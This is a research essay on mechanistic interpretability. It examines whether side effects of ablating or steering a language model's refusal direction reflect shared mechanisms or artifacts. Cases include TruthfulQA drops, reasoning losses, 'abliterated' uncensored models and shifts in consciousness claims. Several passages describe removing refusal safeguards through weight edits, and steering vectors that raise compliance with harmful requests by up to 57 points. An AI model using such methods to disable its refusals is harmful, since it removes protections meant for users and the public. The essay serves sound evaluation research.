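If ablating the refusal direction also makes a model worse at correcting false claims, the two behaviors may share a mechanism. The intact model might use one signal, something like "this request is dubious", both to refuse and to correct. But the ablation could also have harmed correction without any shared mechanism, because the estimated direction contained part of another concept, because zero was an unusual value for the component along that direction, or because the model ended up in a state it never normally reaches.

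Both hypotheses predict the side effect itself, so observing it can't favor either. Researchers need results on which the hypotheses disagree.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If the mechanism is shared, the side effect should persist when researchers ablate a cleaner estimate of the direction. They can get one by adding prompts or by matching the topics of the two prompt sets more closely. If the side effect came from a difference in topic between the sets, it should shrink as the direction reflects less of that difference. Researchers have to judge the estimate by something other than the side effect, because it would be circular to pick the direction that harms correction least and then conclude that correction doesn't depend on refusal.

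The side effect should also *grow with dose*. Researchers can remove a fraction k of the component:

x' = x − k r̂(r̂ᵀx)

If refusal and correction share a mechanism, both should weaken as k, the fraction of the component removed, rises from 0 to 1. They may weaken at different rates, because one may need less of the signal than the other. If unusual states cause the side effect, correction may hold steady until the component leaves its normal range. In the earlier example, the component averaged 7 on one set of prompts and 2 on the other. On a prompt where it is 7, a k of 5/7 lowers it to 2, which is still a common value on other prompts. A side effect that appears only as the component falls from 2 to 0 may therefore be an artifact. This test misses leaked concepts, because their effects also grow smoothly with k.

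*Steering should reverse the change.* Adding the direction should make the model refuse more and correct more. If adding it changes the score on B by Δ₊, and subtracting the same amount changes the score by Δ₋, researchers can split the result into two parts:

reversing part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/2
non-reversing part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

Suppose pushing the model's activations one way along a direction changes the test score by +6 points, and pushing them the opposite way changes it by −10. The part of the effect that reverses with the push is 8 points, and the part that doesn't is −2. General damage lowers the score whichever way researchers push, so it shows up in the non-reversing part, as does a ceiling or floor on the test. The effect of a leaked concept reverses just as that of a shared signal does, so this split can't distinguish between them.

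In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports a case that fails the reversal test. Steering four models toward hallucination raised the average hallucination rating of their written answers from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, and steering them away from it raised the rating to about the same level. When the models chose between two given answers, the same directions changed their choices as intended in seven of eight cases, so the result of a reversal test can depend on the question format.

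The side effect should usually *recur in other models*, at least in those with similar training. But if researchers use the same two sets of prompts in every model, every direction may reflect the same difference in topic between the sets, and the artifact will then recur too. Finally, the side effect should *exceed the effect of matched controls*, which are interventions that disturb the model about as much without targeting A. The evidence on random directions shows that the choice of control matters a great deal.

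### Lower scores on TruthfulQA

The best-documented side effect of refusal ablation is a lower score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because they believe a myth. Arditi and colleagues gave it to their 13 models, along with five tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. Ablating the refusal direction lowered every model's TruthfulQA score, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. On the other tests, the average loss was under 1 point, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on grade-school mathematics fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

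If ablation did nothing and each model's TruthfulQA score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 scores would fall in about one of every 8,000 experiments. Models from one family have similar training, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA categories such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the topics that models refuse. In one example, they asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The intact model disputed that the government was lying. The ablated model called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Disputing a question's premise is a little like declining to answer it, so a shared mechanism is plausible here.

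Earlier research removed a model's refusals through further training instead of ablation, and the model's TruthfulQA scores also fell. That training didn't set any component to zero, so an artifact of ablation can't explain that drop. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because training a model to give harmful answers could also teach it to go along with false claims, even if the original model used separate mechanisms to refuse harmful requests and reject false claims.

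Wollschläger and colleagues come closest to testing a cleaner direction. In seven models, they compared the difference-in-means direction with one they optimized to affect refusal without changing answers to harmless instructions. The two ablations suppressed refusal about equally. They scored TruthfulQA by the share of the probability on the listed answers that the model gave to the true ones, so the scores don't depend on whether the model used refusal phrases.

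| Model | Intact | Difference in means ablated | Optimized direction ablated | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

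On average, the optimized direction avoided about 40% of the loss while removing about as much refusal, so that part of the loss is not an inevitable result of losing refusal. The natural explanation is that the difference in means had picked up something unrelated to refusal. Another possibility is that the optimized direction may have spared a signal that refusal and truthfulness share, and blocked refusal through a pathway that the intact model doesn't use. Its side effects would then be smaller because it was a less faithful test of the intact mechanism.

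A shared mechanism could explain the remaining 60% of the loss, but so could the choice of prompts used in the optimization. The optimization protected answers to ordinary harmless instructions, not to questions about myths and conspiracies. A direction also optimized on such questions might avoid more of the loss, so the 60% is better treated as an upper limit on the unavoidable loss than as a measurement of it.

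Wollschläger and colleagues also varied how strongly the optimization favored preserving other behavior in Qwen 2.5 3B. As they increased this preference, the average loss on four tests at first shrank while the effect on refusal weakened only slightly. Beyond a certain point, the effect on refusal dropped sharply. We should expect such a limit if refusal and other abilities overlap, but it could also come from the search itself, which allowed only one direction.

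In 14 of 18 comparisons on three other standard tests, ablating the optimized direction changed scores less than ablating the difference in means. Some of the changes were improvements. Ablating the optimized direction raised Llama 3 8B's mathematics score from 63.5 to 66.2, and the team counted this as a larger side effect than the 1-point loss from ablating the difference in means. Counting improvements as side effects is right if the aim is to leave the model unchanged.

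Steering can damage some abilities even when it largely preserves others. Raj chose steering strengths to keep losses on three standard tests within 3 points, but at those strengths, accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average. The set had only 64 problems, and 42 of the 56 individual changes were compatible with zero, so the average is more trustworthy than any single result.

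Two experiments would help explain the TruthfulQA loss. One is to score sensitive categories, such as conspiracies, separately from harmless ones, such as proverbs. The loss should be larger on conspiracies than on proverbs if it is linked to refusal, and similar on both if it comes from general damage. The other is to add a small amount of the refusal direction and see whether scores rise.

### Losses on hard reasoning problems

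Ablation can do more damage in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) ablated refusal directions in four such models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. The ablated models scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score, so a score of 60 would fall to between 42 and 57.

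Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability. General disruption would produce much the same results, because a slight rise in errors at each step can go unnoticed in a short answer but spoil a long chain of thought. Some of the smaller losses may also be noise, since the mathematics competition has only 30 questions.

The best evidence for disruption comes from chains of thought that never finished. The team tested two refusal directions per model, one taken from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations during the chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, 2.4% of outputs were unfinished before ablation, 4.1% after ablating the chain-of-thought direction, and 39.9% after ablating the end-of-prompt direction. Some of the outputs were endless loops or gibberish. Both ablations removed most refusals, so if losing refusal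 had caused the breakdown, it should have appeared in both cases.

The team used the less disruptive kind of direction for the reasoning tests, so breakdowns on that scale probably don't explain those losses. But that direction might partly separate planning from not planning, because it was averaged over whole chains of thought. Those that end in refusal probably contain discussion of rules and risks, while those that end in an answer probably contain planning. Ablating the direction could therefore hurt mathematical performance by interfering with planning. Repeating the ablation with a direction computed from refusals and answers that involve similar amounts of planning would test this.

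### Optimism about Polish stocks

People who publish "uncensored" models often remove the refusal direction from the weights, which they call abliteration. In principle, this has the same effect as directional ablation at every layer. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects in a task that gives a model nothing to refuse, comparing Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with versions that one developer had abliterated.

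Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. Each made five predictions a week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in all. All four models read the same analysts' reports and the same debate. Neither intact model ever refused.

The modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the intact one (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the modified Qwen did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Average confidence, which the models rated from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

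Much of the design is careful. Fafuła named greater optimism as a hypothesis before collecting the data. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole weeks, because predictions made in the same week draw on the same news. A rising market can't explain the difference, since all the models were tested on the same market and the modified versions were more optimistic in falling weeks too. Fafuła also compared the exact text that reached each model and found that outdated formatting instructions had garbled the modified Gemma's prompt. The reported results come from a complete rerun. An earlier pilot compared two versions compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold up. Researchers who download other people's modified models can easily mistake such artifacts of the surrounding software for effects of ablation.

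General disruption does not explain the optimism well. In every model, all five answers agreed in 91 to 95% of cases, so the modified versions were not simply noisier. The modified Qwen also followed the instructions for its answers as well as the intact one did.

Missing controls limit what we can conclude from the study. It did not ablate a random direction for comparison, so we can't tell whether the refusal direction matters or whether any similar edit would make a model more optimistic. The developer has not fully published the procedure, so the edit may have changed more than one direction. The study also did not test intermediate ablation strengths or steering in the opposite direction. Agreement between two model families is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because if ablation raised or lowered optimism arbitrarily in each family, the two shifts would still have the same sign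 half the time.

Fafuła argues that any difference must be a pure side effect because the task triggers no refusals. That is true of the models' behavior, but a model's activations can have a nonzero component along the refusal direction even when it doesn't refuse. This component might be a signal for caution that is too weak to trigger a refusal but normally tempers the model's forecasts. In that case, optimism and refusal would share a mechanism. Or the component might be a constant on these prompts that has nothing to do with caution. If it were 2 in Gemma and −2 in Qwen, setting it to zero would lower it in Gemma and raise it in Qwen, which could shift confidence in opposite directions even if confidence and refusal were unrelated.

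The intact models could help separate these explanations. If caution lowers forecasts, the intact model should predict fewer rises on prompts where its activations have a larger component along the refusal direction, even after accounting for how bad the news is. This test doesn't use ablation, so ablation artifacts can't affect it.

Ablation might also make a model more affirmative in general. Fafuła concedes that the optimism could reflect a broader shift toward positivity or agreeableness and have nothing to do with finance. Such a shift could also explain why the ablated Llama model accepted the premise about UFOs, and any change in how readily an ablated model says that something has a mind. Reversing the question would test this. Suppose a model says yes half the time, both when asked whether a stock will rise and when asked whether it will fall. If ablation makes it more optimistic,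 the figures might become 60% and 40%. If ablation makes it more affirmative, both might become 60%. The models in Fafuła's study chose between "bull" and "bear", which rules out a simple preference for the word "yes" but not a preference for the more positive option.

The refusal direction may carry a broader signal that the model uses whenever it disagrees, declines or predicts a bad outcome. If ablating it produced a general tendency to affirm, that effect would reflect a shared mechanism and would not be an artifact in the usual sense. But it would be wrong to describe the mechanism as a link between refusal and financial judgment.

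### Removing the overlap

Researchers can also remove a suspected overlap from the intervention and see whether the side effect disappears. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) did this for steering in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness, none explicitly about refusal, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Depending on the trait, compliance rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

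In five of the models, the more a steering vector pointed away from the refusal direction, the more it raised compliance with one type of adversarial prompt as a side effect, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. The team then used the formula for directional ablation to remove the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it.

The side effects shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, the average change in compliance with that type of prompt fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. If the side effects had depended entirely on that component, they should have vanished.

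Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remainder. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one. Later layers may also rebuild the refusal component from what is left of the steering vector, which is possible because they changed the vector and not the residual stream. Vectors pointing away from refusal might also have something else in common, such as a general push toward compliance, which would produce a strong correlation even if the refusal component contributed little to the effect.

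Even the reduction could have a cause other than a link with refusal, because removing a component shortens the vector. If the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.5, it loses 13% of its length, and a shorter vector might have weaker side effects whatever its direction. Researchers could restore the original length, or remove an equally large component along another direction and compare the side effects.

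The same test can separate the two hypotheses for ablation if researchers measure both behaviors. They would take the direction for A, remove its overlap with a direction for B, and ablate what is left. If the overlap was an artifact, the side effect on B should disappear while the effect on A stays about the same. If the overlap was a signal that both behaviors depend on, the effect on A should weaken too.

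A small overlap doesn't mean side effects will be small. Raj steered each of seven behaviors and measured the effect on the other six, in four models and at seven depths, for 1,176 measurements in total. The cosine similarity of two directions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering one behavior on the other. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04, so similarity weakly predicted which way the other behavior would change and barely predicted by how much. Li and colleagues found a much closer relationship, possibly because they compared vectors within one model by their effect on one outcome, while Raj's measurements mix many behaviors and depths.

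### Choosing a control

The most common control is to ablate a random direction. This control is often too weak, because ablation removes only the activation's component along the chosen direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. If the component along the refusal direction is a fifth of the length, ablating the refusal direction changes the activation about 13 times as much. A random ablation may then leave B unharmed only because it changes the activation so little.

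A *norm-matched control* tests whether the size of the change alone explains a side effect. In steering, researchers add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In ablation, they can subtract from each activation a random vector as long as the component that ablation would remove. If the side effect is much larger with the real direction, the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

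A norm-matched vector may still point in a direction in which the model's activations hardly vary. To avoid this, researchers can use a *label-shuffled control*, in which they randomly reassign the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the original prompts and recompute the difference in means. The resulting direction reflects how activations normally vary on those prompts. But shuffling removes the difference in topic between the sets along with the difference in harm, so a direction that mixes refusal with topic will outperform this control as easily as a direction for refusal alone. To detect this mixing, researchers need a direction computed from two sets of prompts that differ in topic but not in whether the model refuses.

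The most demanding of these controls against general damage is *a control matched for disruption elsewhere*. Raj took random directions and adjusted their strength until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. This matches the interventions by effect instead of size. Researchers who use this control to study a side effect on B should exclude prompts that involve B from the unrelated set, because matching on them would remove part of the effect being tested.

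Raj compared 109 steering interventions with norm-matched, label-shuffled and disruption-matched controls. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control averaged near zero. This is strong evidence that the directions had a specific effect on their targets. The controls were scored only on the target behavior, so they don't show that the side effects were specific. The side effects on ordinary text prediction look generic, since stronger interventions did more harm across all the behaviors, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

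Random directions are not always neutral, either. In the aphasia study described earlier, ablating a random direction eliminated the syndrome almost as often as ablating the direction for it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found another case in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, when they steered stories written by the model OLMo-3.1-32B. They compared a direction for social events, which change the relationships between characters, with a random direction at right angles to it. At the two highest steering strengths, the random direction also lowered the share of social events.

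At the lower of these two strengths, steering toward social events raised their share by 17.1 points, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. The reversing part is therefore 20.7 points and the non-reversing part is −3.6. At the highest strength, the two parts are 29.4 and −3.3. Most of the effect was specific to the direction, but comparing the steered results only with the intact model would overstate how well the direction suppresses social events and understate how well it promotes them. In a pilot with a Gemma model, steering either way lowered the share at high strengths, and many stories broke down, so the pilot is not evidence that the direction controlled social events in Gemma.

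Jung and colleagues used a single random vector in one model, so their result shows that a random direction can have an effect, but not how often this happens. Researchers should test many random directions to estimate that. If the direction being studied were no different from 20 random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time, so a larger effect than all 20 is only modest evidence that the direction is special.

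### The tests and their limits

The table lists the tests for when ablating a direction for A also changes B. The third column gives the result to expect from each test if the change in B comes from the kind of artifact that test can detect.

| Test | Expected if the mechanism is shared | Expected from an artifact | What the test cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the direction again with more prompts and better-matched topics | The effect on B persists | The effect shrinks if another concept had leaked in | Whether a trained direction is cleaner or uses another pathway |
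| Ablate in steps | B changes along with A | B changes only outside the component's normal range | Whether a concept leaked in, since its effect also grows with dose |
| Steer in both directions | B changes in opposite ways | Both directions harm B | Whether a concept leaked in, since its effect also reverses |
| Replace the component with its average on B's prompts instead of zero | The effect persists if the signal varies between those prompts | The effect disappears if zero was the problem | Whether B uses a shared signal that is constant on those prompts |
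| Compare prompts in the intact model | B varies with the component along the direction | B and the component are unrelated | Whether some third factor affects both |
| Remove the overlap with a direction for B | The effects on A and B both weaken | Only the effect on B weakens | Whether later layers rebuild the overlap |
| Suppress A by another method, such as training | B changes again | B does not change | Whether the other method has side effects of its own |
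| Repeat in other models with different prompts | B usually changes in the same way | The change varies between models | Whether a mechanism exists in only some models |
| Reverse the wording of the questions about B | The change follows the content | The change follows the wording | Whether refusal itself depends on a general tendency to say no |
| Compare with many controls matched for size or disruption | The real direction affects B more | The controls affect B about as much | Whether a concept leaked in, since it can also beat such controls |

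## A case examined: refusal, attributions of mind and theory of mind

Two papers from the same team use the same ablation to argue that some behaviors share a mechanism and that others are separate. Developers often train chat models not to claim that they are conscious, because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street et al., March 2026) examines whether this training also harms theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street et al., July 2026) adds a second intervention and many more survey questions.

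The paper concludes that a model's attributions of mind are "dissociable" from its theory of mind, that social reasoning is "mechanistically independent", and that safety training entangles claims of consciousness with harmless beliefs about animals and spirits.

### What the ablation changed

Both papers study the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Kim and colleagues ablated each model's refusal direction, then gave the models a psychological questionnaire about which things have minds. Its questions include how much free will a car has and how much consciousness the average reptile has. The models answered each question 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10. Five more questions were about whether the model itself is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul.

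In the July study, the team also steered the intact models by adding a difference-in-means direction to their activations, computed from exchanges in which a chatbot either affirmed or denied being conscious. They chose the steering settings partly by how much these raised a model's claims about itself, so the rise in those claims is less informative than the other changes. The table gives the average ratings across the three models and, where the team collected them, the average ratings of 500 US adults.

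| What the question was about | Intact | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, trees and other nature | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

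All the changes were statistically significant except those for humans. On a scale of 0 to 3, belief in 13 supernatural or disputed phenomena, such as ghosts and crystal healing, also rose from 1.20 to 1.63 after ablation and to 2.11 after steering.

The harmful prompts used to find the refusal direction rarely treated AI systems as people, so the direction is unlikely to have picked up that topic from them. The team had another language model rate all 260 prompts for this, and only six scored above the minimum.

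Ablation moved only the models' ratings of animals closer to people's. The intact models' ratings of chatbots, technology and nature were already within 0.2 points of the human averages, and ablation raised them to about 2 points above those averages.

The March results are stronger evidence than the July results that attributions to humans are an exception. In July, the 95% confidence interval for the change in ratings of humans ran from −0.5 to 1.5, so the rise could be almost as large as the estimated rise for animals. In March, Kim and colleagues compared the effects directly and found that the rise was 1.3 points smaller for humans than for everything else (0.7 to 2.0). Ratings of humans also started at about 7, so they had less room to rise.

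### Three models and one average

The close match between intact models and people comes from averaging. Llama rated chatbots at 5.65, while the two Gemma models rated them at 0.75 and 0.83. None of the three was close to the human average of 2.57.

Averaging also hides large differences in the effect of ablation. The next table shows how strongly each model claimed to be conscious. The March study tested the models with and without written reasoning before the answer.

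| Model | July, intact | July, ablated | March, rise with reasoning | March, rise without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.34 | 6.29 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.88 | 7.56 | 3.64 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.97 | 0.22 |

The July paper reports an average rise of 2.3 points, but Gemma-2-2B accounted for 84% of the total rise. Gemma-2-9B's answers still denied that it was conscious, although ablation removed nearly all of its refusals of harmful requests. In the March study, its score rose by almost 2 points when it reasoned before answering, which suggests that the answer format also matters. The format made an even larger difference in that study to scores for belief in God, which ablation raised by 6 points out of 10 in Gemma-2-2B with written reasoning and not at all without it.

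Gemma-2-9B's claim to be an agent rose from 0.05 to 3.37 in July, and it was the model's only claim about itself that rose substantially. The question defines an agent as something whose belief-like and desire-like states explain its actions, so a model could accept that description without claiming any experience.

These differences matter for the explanation that Kim and colleagues favor, in which suppressing a model's claims about its own consciousness also suppresses its attributions of mind to other things. They acknowledge that whether self-attribution is a "true causal mediator remains to be tested", and that testing this would require controlling for other effects of safety training. The similar effects of ablation and steering don't show that self-attribution is the mediator, since both could act on something else, such as a general tendency to agree.

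Gemma-2-9B provides some evidence against mediation. In July, ablation raised its ratings of animals from 2.92 to 4.12 and of chatbots from 0.83 to 2.16, while its claims to be conscious barely changed. But a rating near zero can hide a change in the model's internal state. A better test would ablate the refusal direction while holding the component along the consciousness direction at its value in the intact model. If ratings of animals still rose as much, the effect would not depend on that component.

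### Null results on theory of mind

The case for dissociation depends on the ablation leaving theory of mind intact. Both studies tested this with MoToMQA and HI-ToM. MoToMQA has true-or-false statements about what characters in short stories think and want, and HI-ToM has questions about objects that characters move and tell each other about. Neither score changed significantly.

The July estimate for MoToMQA, which had only 70 statements, is a loss of 1.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 3.2. HI-ToM had 200 questions, and the team's estimates for it differ between experiments.

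| Experiment | Written reasoning | Change on HI-ToM, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, March | Yes | −4.2 | −9.1 to 0.8 |
| Ablation, March | No | +2.0 | −1.7 to 5.7 |
| Ablation, July | No | +0.2 | −1.8 to 2.1 |
| Steering, July | No | −6.8 | −10.1 to −3.5 |

The March intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper. The July methods section describes written reasoning, but according to the note under the results, the models answered without it.

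The July ablation result is good evidence that any average effect on immediate answers is small. It would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, though the MoToMQA result would not. With written reasoning, however, the March result is compatible with a loss of 9 points, and the estimated loss for Gemma-2-9B alone was 8 points, with an interval from a loss of about 16 points to almost no change.

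The March paper reports a p-value of 0.063 in the text for that average loss of 4.2 points, and 0.567 in the table, after correction for multiple comparisons. Such corrections protect against claiming effects that aren't there, but they also make it easier to support a claim that an effect is absent.

Steering lowered the HI-ToM score by 6.8 points from a baseline of 40.5. Kim and colleagues mention this exception in the note under their results table, but they write in their abstract that the shifts occur without impairing theory of mind. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reported that the ability "remained completely unaffected". The loss may reflect general disruption, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also fell by 2.1 points (−4.5 to 0.2). But the loss is significant and occurred on one of only two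 theory-of-mind tests in the July study, so the steering results can't support independence.

The tests may also be too insensitive. The example HI-ToM question in both papers is about where some grapes really are, which the model can answer without working out anyone's beliefs. Including such questions in the average would make a loss in theory of mind look smaller. Accuracy can also stay the same after a disturbance large enough to shift a rating from 0 to 10.

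Even perfect null results would show only a single dissociation, possibly one that holds only for some models. Kim and colleagues mention that when they began the project, all the models they examined did worse on theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed. They say this changed with each new release, but give no figures.

### Angles in one model

The claim of mechanistic independence also relies on the geometry of directions in Llama-3-8B. Kim and colleagues compared the model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In both versions, they computed directions from pairs of contrasting replies. The safety direction separates replies that refuse harmful instructions from replies that comply with them. The mind-attribution direction separates replies that affirm that things have minds from replies that deny it, and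 the theory-of-mind direction separates right from wrong answers about characters' mental states.

Averaged over the layers, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions widened from 100° to 110°, and the angle between the safety and consciousness directions widened from 94° to 100°. The angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions stayed at 86°. The team concludes that training made the model represent attributions of mind as unsafe but left social reasoning unchanged.

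They tested this with the best control in either paper, a placebo that kept the questionnaire's subjects but replaced their mental attributes with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability instead of its consciousness. The cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the safety direction changed by only 0.036 (p = 0.23), compared with −0.17 for mind attribution. The presence of robots and animals therefore can't explain the result. If the placebo also contrasted affirming and denying replies, agreement in general can't explain it either.

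But the placebo claims differ from the mental ones in plausibility as well as topic. Robots are durable and cheetahs are fast, but few people would say that a mountain has free will. Instruction tuning may have linked refusal to rejecting doubtful claims of any kind. A second placebo made of false physical claims, such as that a television set digests food, would help separate this explanation from one specific to claims about minds.

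In March, Kim and colleagues also reported a control with different subjects and no mental attributes, which the July paper omits. The control's similarity to the safety direction rose by 0.117 during instruction tuning (p = 0.007), which makes the opposite shift for mind attribution more striking. But because an unrelated topic can shift during tuning, the lack of change for theory of mind doesn't by itself show that training had no effect on it.

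The average over layers hides some change in theory of mind as well. At layer 32, the last one, the angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions narrowed from 85° to 77°, so their cosine similarity rose by 0.14. Since the average change was about zero, other layers must have moved the opposite way. The significance tests also treat the 32 layers as independent observations, but each layer's activations include everything the earlier layers added, so the p-values are probably too small.

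None of these angles could establish independence, because even orthogonal directions can affect each other through later layers. The most relevant angle would be the one between the mind-attribution and theory-of-mind directions, but the team compared each with a safety direction instead. That safety direction separates refusing from complying, while the refusal direction they ablated separates harmful from harmless instructions. The angles would help explain the ablation results only if those two directions were similar. The team also didn't report angles for Gemma-2-2B, where ablation had by far the largest effect on claims of consciousness.

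### Belief in minds or a tendency to agree

A general tendency to affirm might explain the optimistic forecasts in Fafuła's study. It would also raise all of these scores, because a higher score always means more belief in minds, God or the supernatural.

The answers about the supernatural fit this explanation quite well. In the table, 1 means that something probably doesn't exist and 2 means that it probably does. The last two columns show the intact models' averages plus the effects that Kim and colleagues report.

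| Phenomenon | Intact | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Crystal healing | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2.12 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| Loch Ness monster | 1.25 | 1.35 | 2.05 |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

After steering, the models gave nearly the same answer about all 13 phenomena, including vampires and hypnotism, with averages between 2.05 and 2.16. Their ratings of minds also converged. The intact models rated humans 5.1 points above technology, but the steered models rated them only 0.3 points above it. Steered Gemma-2-2B rated technology higher than humans, at 7.14 compared with 6.79. A reduced ability to distinguish between the questions would explain these results better than a broader conception of minds would.

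The ablated models still distinguished between the questions, so a fixed tendency to give high answers can't explain all of their results. But belief in crystal healing, which doesn't involve attributing a mind to anything, rose by 0.51, while belief in ghosts rose by 0.35. The ablation may have weakened a signal that marks claims as doubtful, which could also help explain the lower TruthfulQA scores after refusal ablation.

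Kim and colleagues gave the ablated and steered models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Some were reverse-worded, such as the statement "All in all, I'm inclined to feel I'm a failure". They write that steering moved responses to all items in a positive direction. If this means that the steered models disagreed more with reverse-worded statements, it counts against the explanation that steering simply made them agree more. But the paper doesn't report the results for these statements separately.

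Neither paper reports the ablated models' answers to the placebo questions, which the team used only to compute directions. Asking the ablated models about the durability of robots would be an easy and direct test. The team could also reanalyze the MoToMQA results by scoring true and false statements separately. If ablation made a model more likely to answer "true", its accuracy might rise from 80% to 90% on true statements and fall from 80% to 70% on false ones. With equal numbers of each, the total score wouldn't change.

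The survey results have another possible explanation. Kim and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the models' answers were from people's. This divergence grows quickly when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. Suppose people split 70 to 30 between two answers. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 99% has a divergence of 0.78, while one that gives both answers 50% has a divergence of 0.08. An intervention could therefore make a model look more human just by making it less certain.

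The example survey prompt also told the model it could decline by choosing the neutral option, so making it less likely to decline could change its answers directly. Steering may also have changed the character the model was playing. Geoff Keeling, one of the researchers, told Live Science that after such strong coaxing toward a human perspective, it is "kind of unsurprising" that a model gives human-like answers.

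Ablating or adding random directions would help separate these possibilities, but neither paper reports doing so in its main text or supplement. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) includes both this control and a stricter one, a direction computed from two sets of harmless inputs. In that study, ablating random directions barely changed the model's lean toward refusal. The same controls could show whether removing an arbitrary direction makes a model more likely to say it believes in vampires.

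### An ablated model as a stand-in

Kim and colleagues use ablation to simulate a model without safety training. But ablation removes one signal and leaves the other effects of that training in place. The mechanism a model learned for denying that it is conscious may not use the refusal direction, which would explain why Gemma-2-9B kept denying it after the ablation.

Ablation can also remove more than what safety training added. Joad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that base models, which have not had instruction tuning, already refuse a substantial share of requests. In Llama, the safety and mind-attribution directions were already more than 90° apart before instruction tuning, and their cosine similarity was about half as negative as it later became. The rest of the change came from instruction tuning, which teaches much more than safety.

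When a model is asked about itself, denying that it has a mind may be a form of refusal. Joad and colleagues, who studied two of the same models, include requests that treat a model as human among those that models refuse. If models also refuse questions about whether they are conscious, an answer of 0 could be a refusal given as a number. A higher rating after ablation would then be an intended effect rather than a side effect. This explanation is less plausible for questions about reptiles or the ocean.

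Researchers could test the effect of safety training more directly by giving two copies of a base model the same instruction tuning but including safety examples for only one. An easier check would be to give the questionnaire to the base version of Llama already used in the geometric analysis, although base models follow a questionnaire's instructions less reliably.

### The other half of the dissociation

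To complete a double dissociation, researchers need an intervention that impairs theory of mind but leaves attributions of mind unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of at least two candidates. In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models, linear probes separated a character's belief from reality, and steering along the probes' directions changed performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

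Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied the mechanism in more detail, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on one street and leaves, then the owner moves it to another. To predict where Alice will look for it, the model has to use her outdated belief instead of the truck's real location. The researchers found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that respond when a belief no longer matches reality, and a later group that retrieves the answer.

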